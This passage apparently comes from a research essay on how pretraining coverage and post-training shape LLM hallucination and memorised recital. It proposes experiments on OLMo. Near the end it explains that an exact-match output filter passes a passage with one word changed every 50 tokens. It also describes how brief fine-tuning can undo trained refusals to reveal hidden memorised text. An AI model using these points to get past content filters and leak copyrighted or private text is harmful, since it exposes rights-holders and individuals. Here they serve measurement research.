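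Coverage also affects the second stage, because a familiar name can stop a model from saying "I don't know". Post-training can in turn change what a model knows. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination and later raised it. They also note that post-training reduces some common misconceptions. In those cases it changes the model's answer rather than teaching it to decline.

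The most serious difficulty is that a model can only withhold errors it can detect. The LLaMA model that Cheang and colleagues trained to decline could not distinguish strong but wrong associations from correct answers. Better incentives would make a model decline more often in such cases, but it would also withhold more correct answers. Post-training can remove most guesses about obscure subjects, but removing confident mistakes about familiar ones would lose more correct answers.

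Niimi's first study mixes the two stages. The prompt discouraged explanations, so GPT-4.1 had little room to warn that it was unsure of a reference. But it also allowed blank fields, so GPT-4.1 could have left out a page number it didn't know. It often supplied a false one instead. GPT-4.1's errors therefore reflect its tendency to fill in blanks as well as gaps in its knowledge. A more cautious model with the same knowledge might have left many volume and page numbers blank.

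The link between citations and accuracy could still hold despite this objection, because it concerns how well the model described the papers it named. How often the model invented information is harder to attribute to density. Niimi's later prompt removed the option of leaving fields blank, so its results are even weaker evidence of what the models would do if they were free to decline.

Researchers could test the two-stage account more cleanly with an open model such as OLMo. They could count the training documents that state each fact, then ask the base and post-trained versions every question twice, once requiring an answer and once allowing the model to decline. If the account is right, accuracy when an answer is required should rise with the number of documents in much the same way for both versions, and most of the difference between them should appear only when they may decline. If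 post-training also changes accuracy when an answer is required, it affects more than the model's tendency to guess.

### Refusals and filters that hide memorised text

Developers can train a chatbot to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages or private details, and they can block output that matches a known source. Neither step necessarily removes the memorised text from the model's parameters, so a chatbot that never recites a novel may have memorised as much of it as a base model that does.

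This second stage acts at the opposite extreme of how often the model has seen something. A chatbot that reliably declined to answer questions about facts it had barely seen, and refused to recite passages it had seen many times, could show few signs of hallucination or memorisation, even though uneven coverage had left it with large gaps and many memorised texts.

The two kinds of refusal probably also rely on different signals. One should respond to missing knowledge and the other to the nature of the request. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* found that declining to answer is separable from refusing harmful requests, but it did not test requests for memorised text. If the separation holds for those requests, developers could reduce either recital or hallucination without affecting the other, even if they share a cause in pretraining.

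Most of the evidence on recital comes from base models, which have not been through post-training. These include GPT-Neo, Pythia and the models trained by Wei and colleagues. The tests of invented concepts and the AA-Omniscience results come from models that had been through post-training. Comparing recital in the first group with hallucination in the second therefore compares what some models have stored with how readily others give an answer.

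Filters also make memorisation harder to measure. A filter that blocks any run of 50 matching tokens would let through a passage with one word changed in every 50, although a reader would recognise the text at once. A low rate of exact recital in a commercial chatbot is therefore poor evidence that the model memorised little in training.

Researchers could find out how much memorised text is hidden by testing the base and post-trained versions of one open model on the same training passages, then briefly fine-tuning the post-trained version on unrelated text that contains no refusals. Any passages the model could then recite again had been hidden. Passages it still couldn't recite might have been overwritten, although the further fine-tuning could itself have erased some of them.
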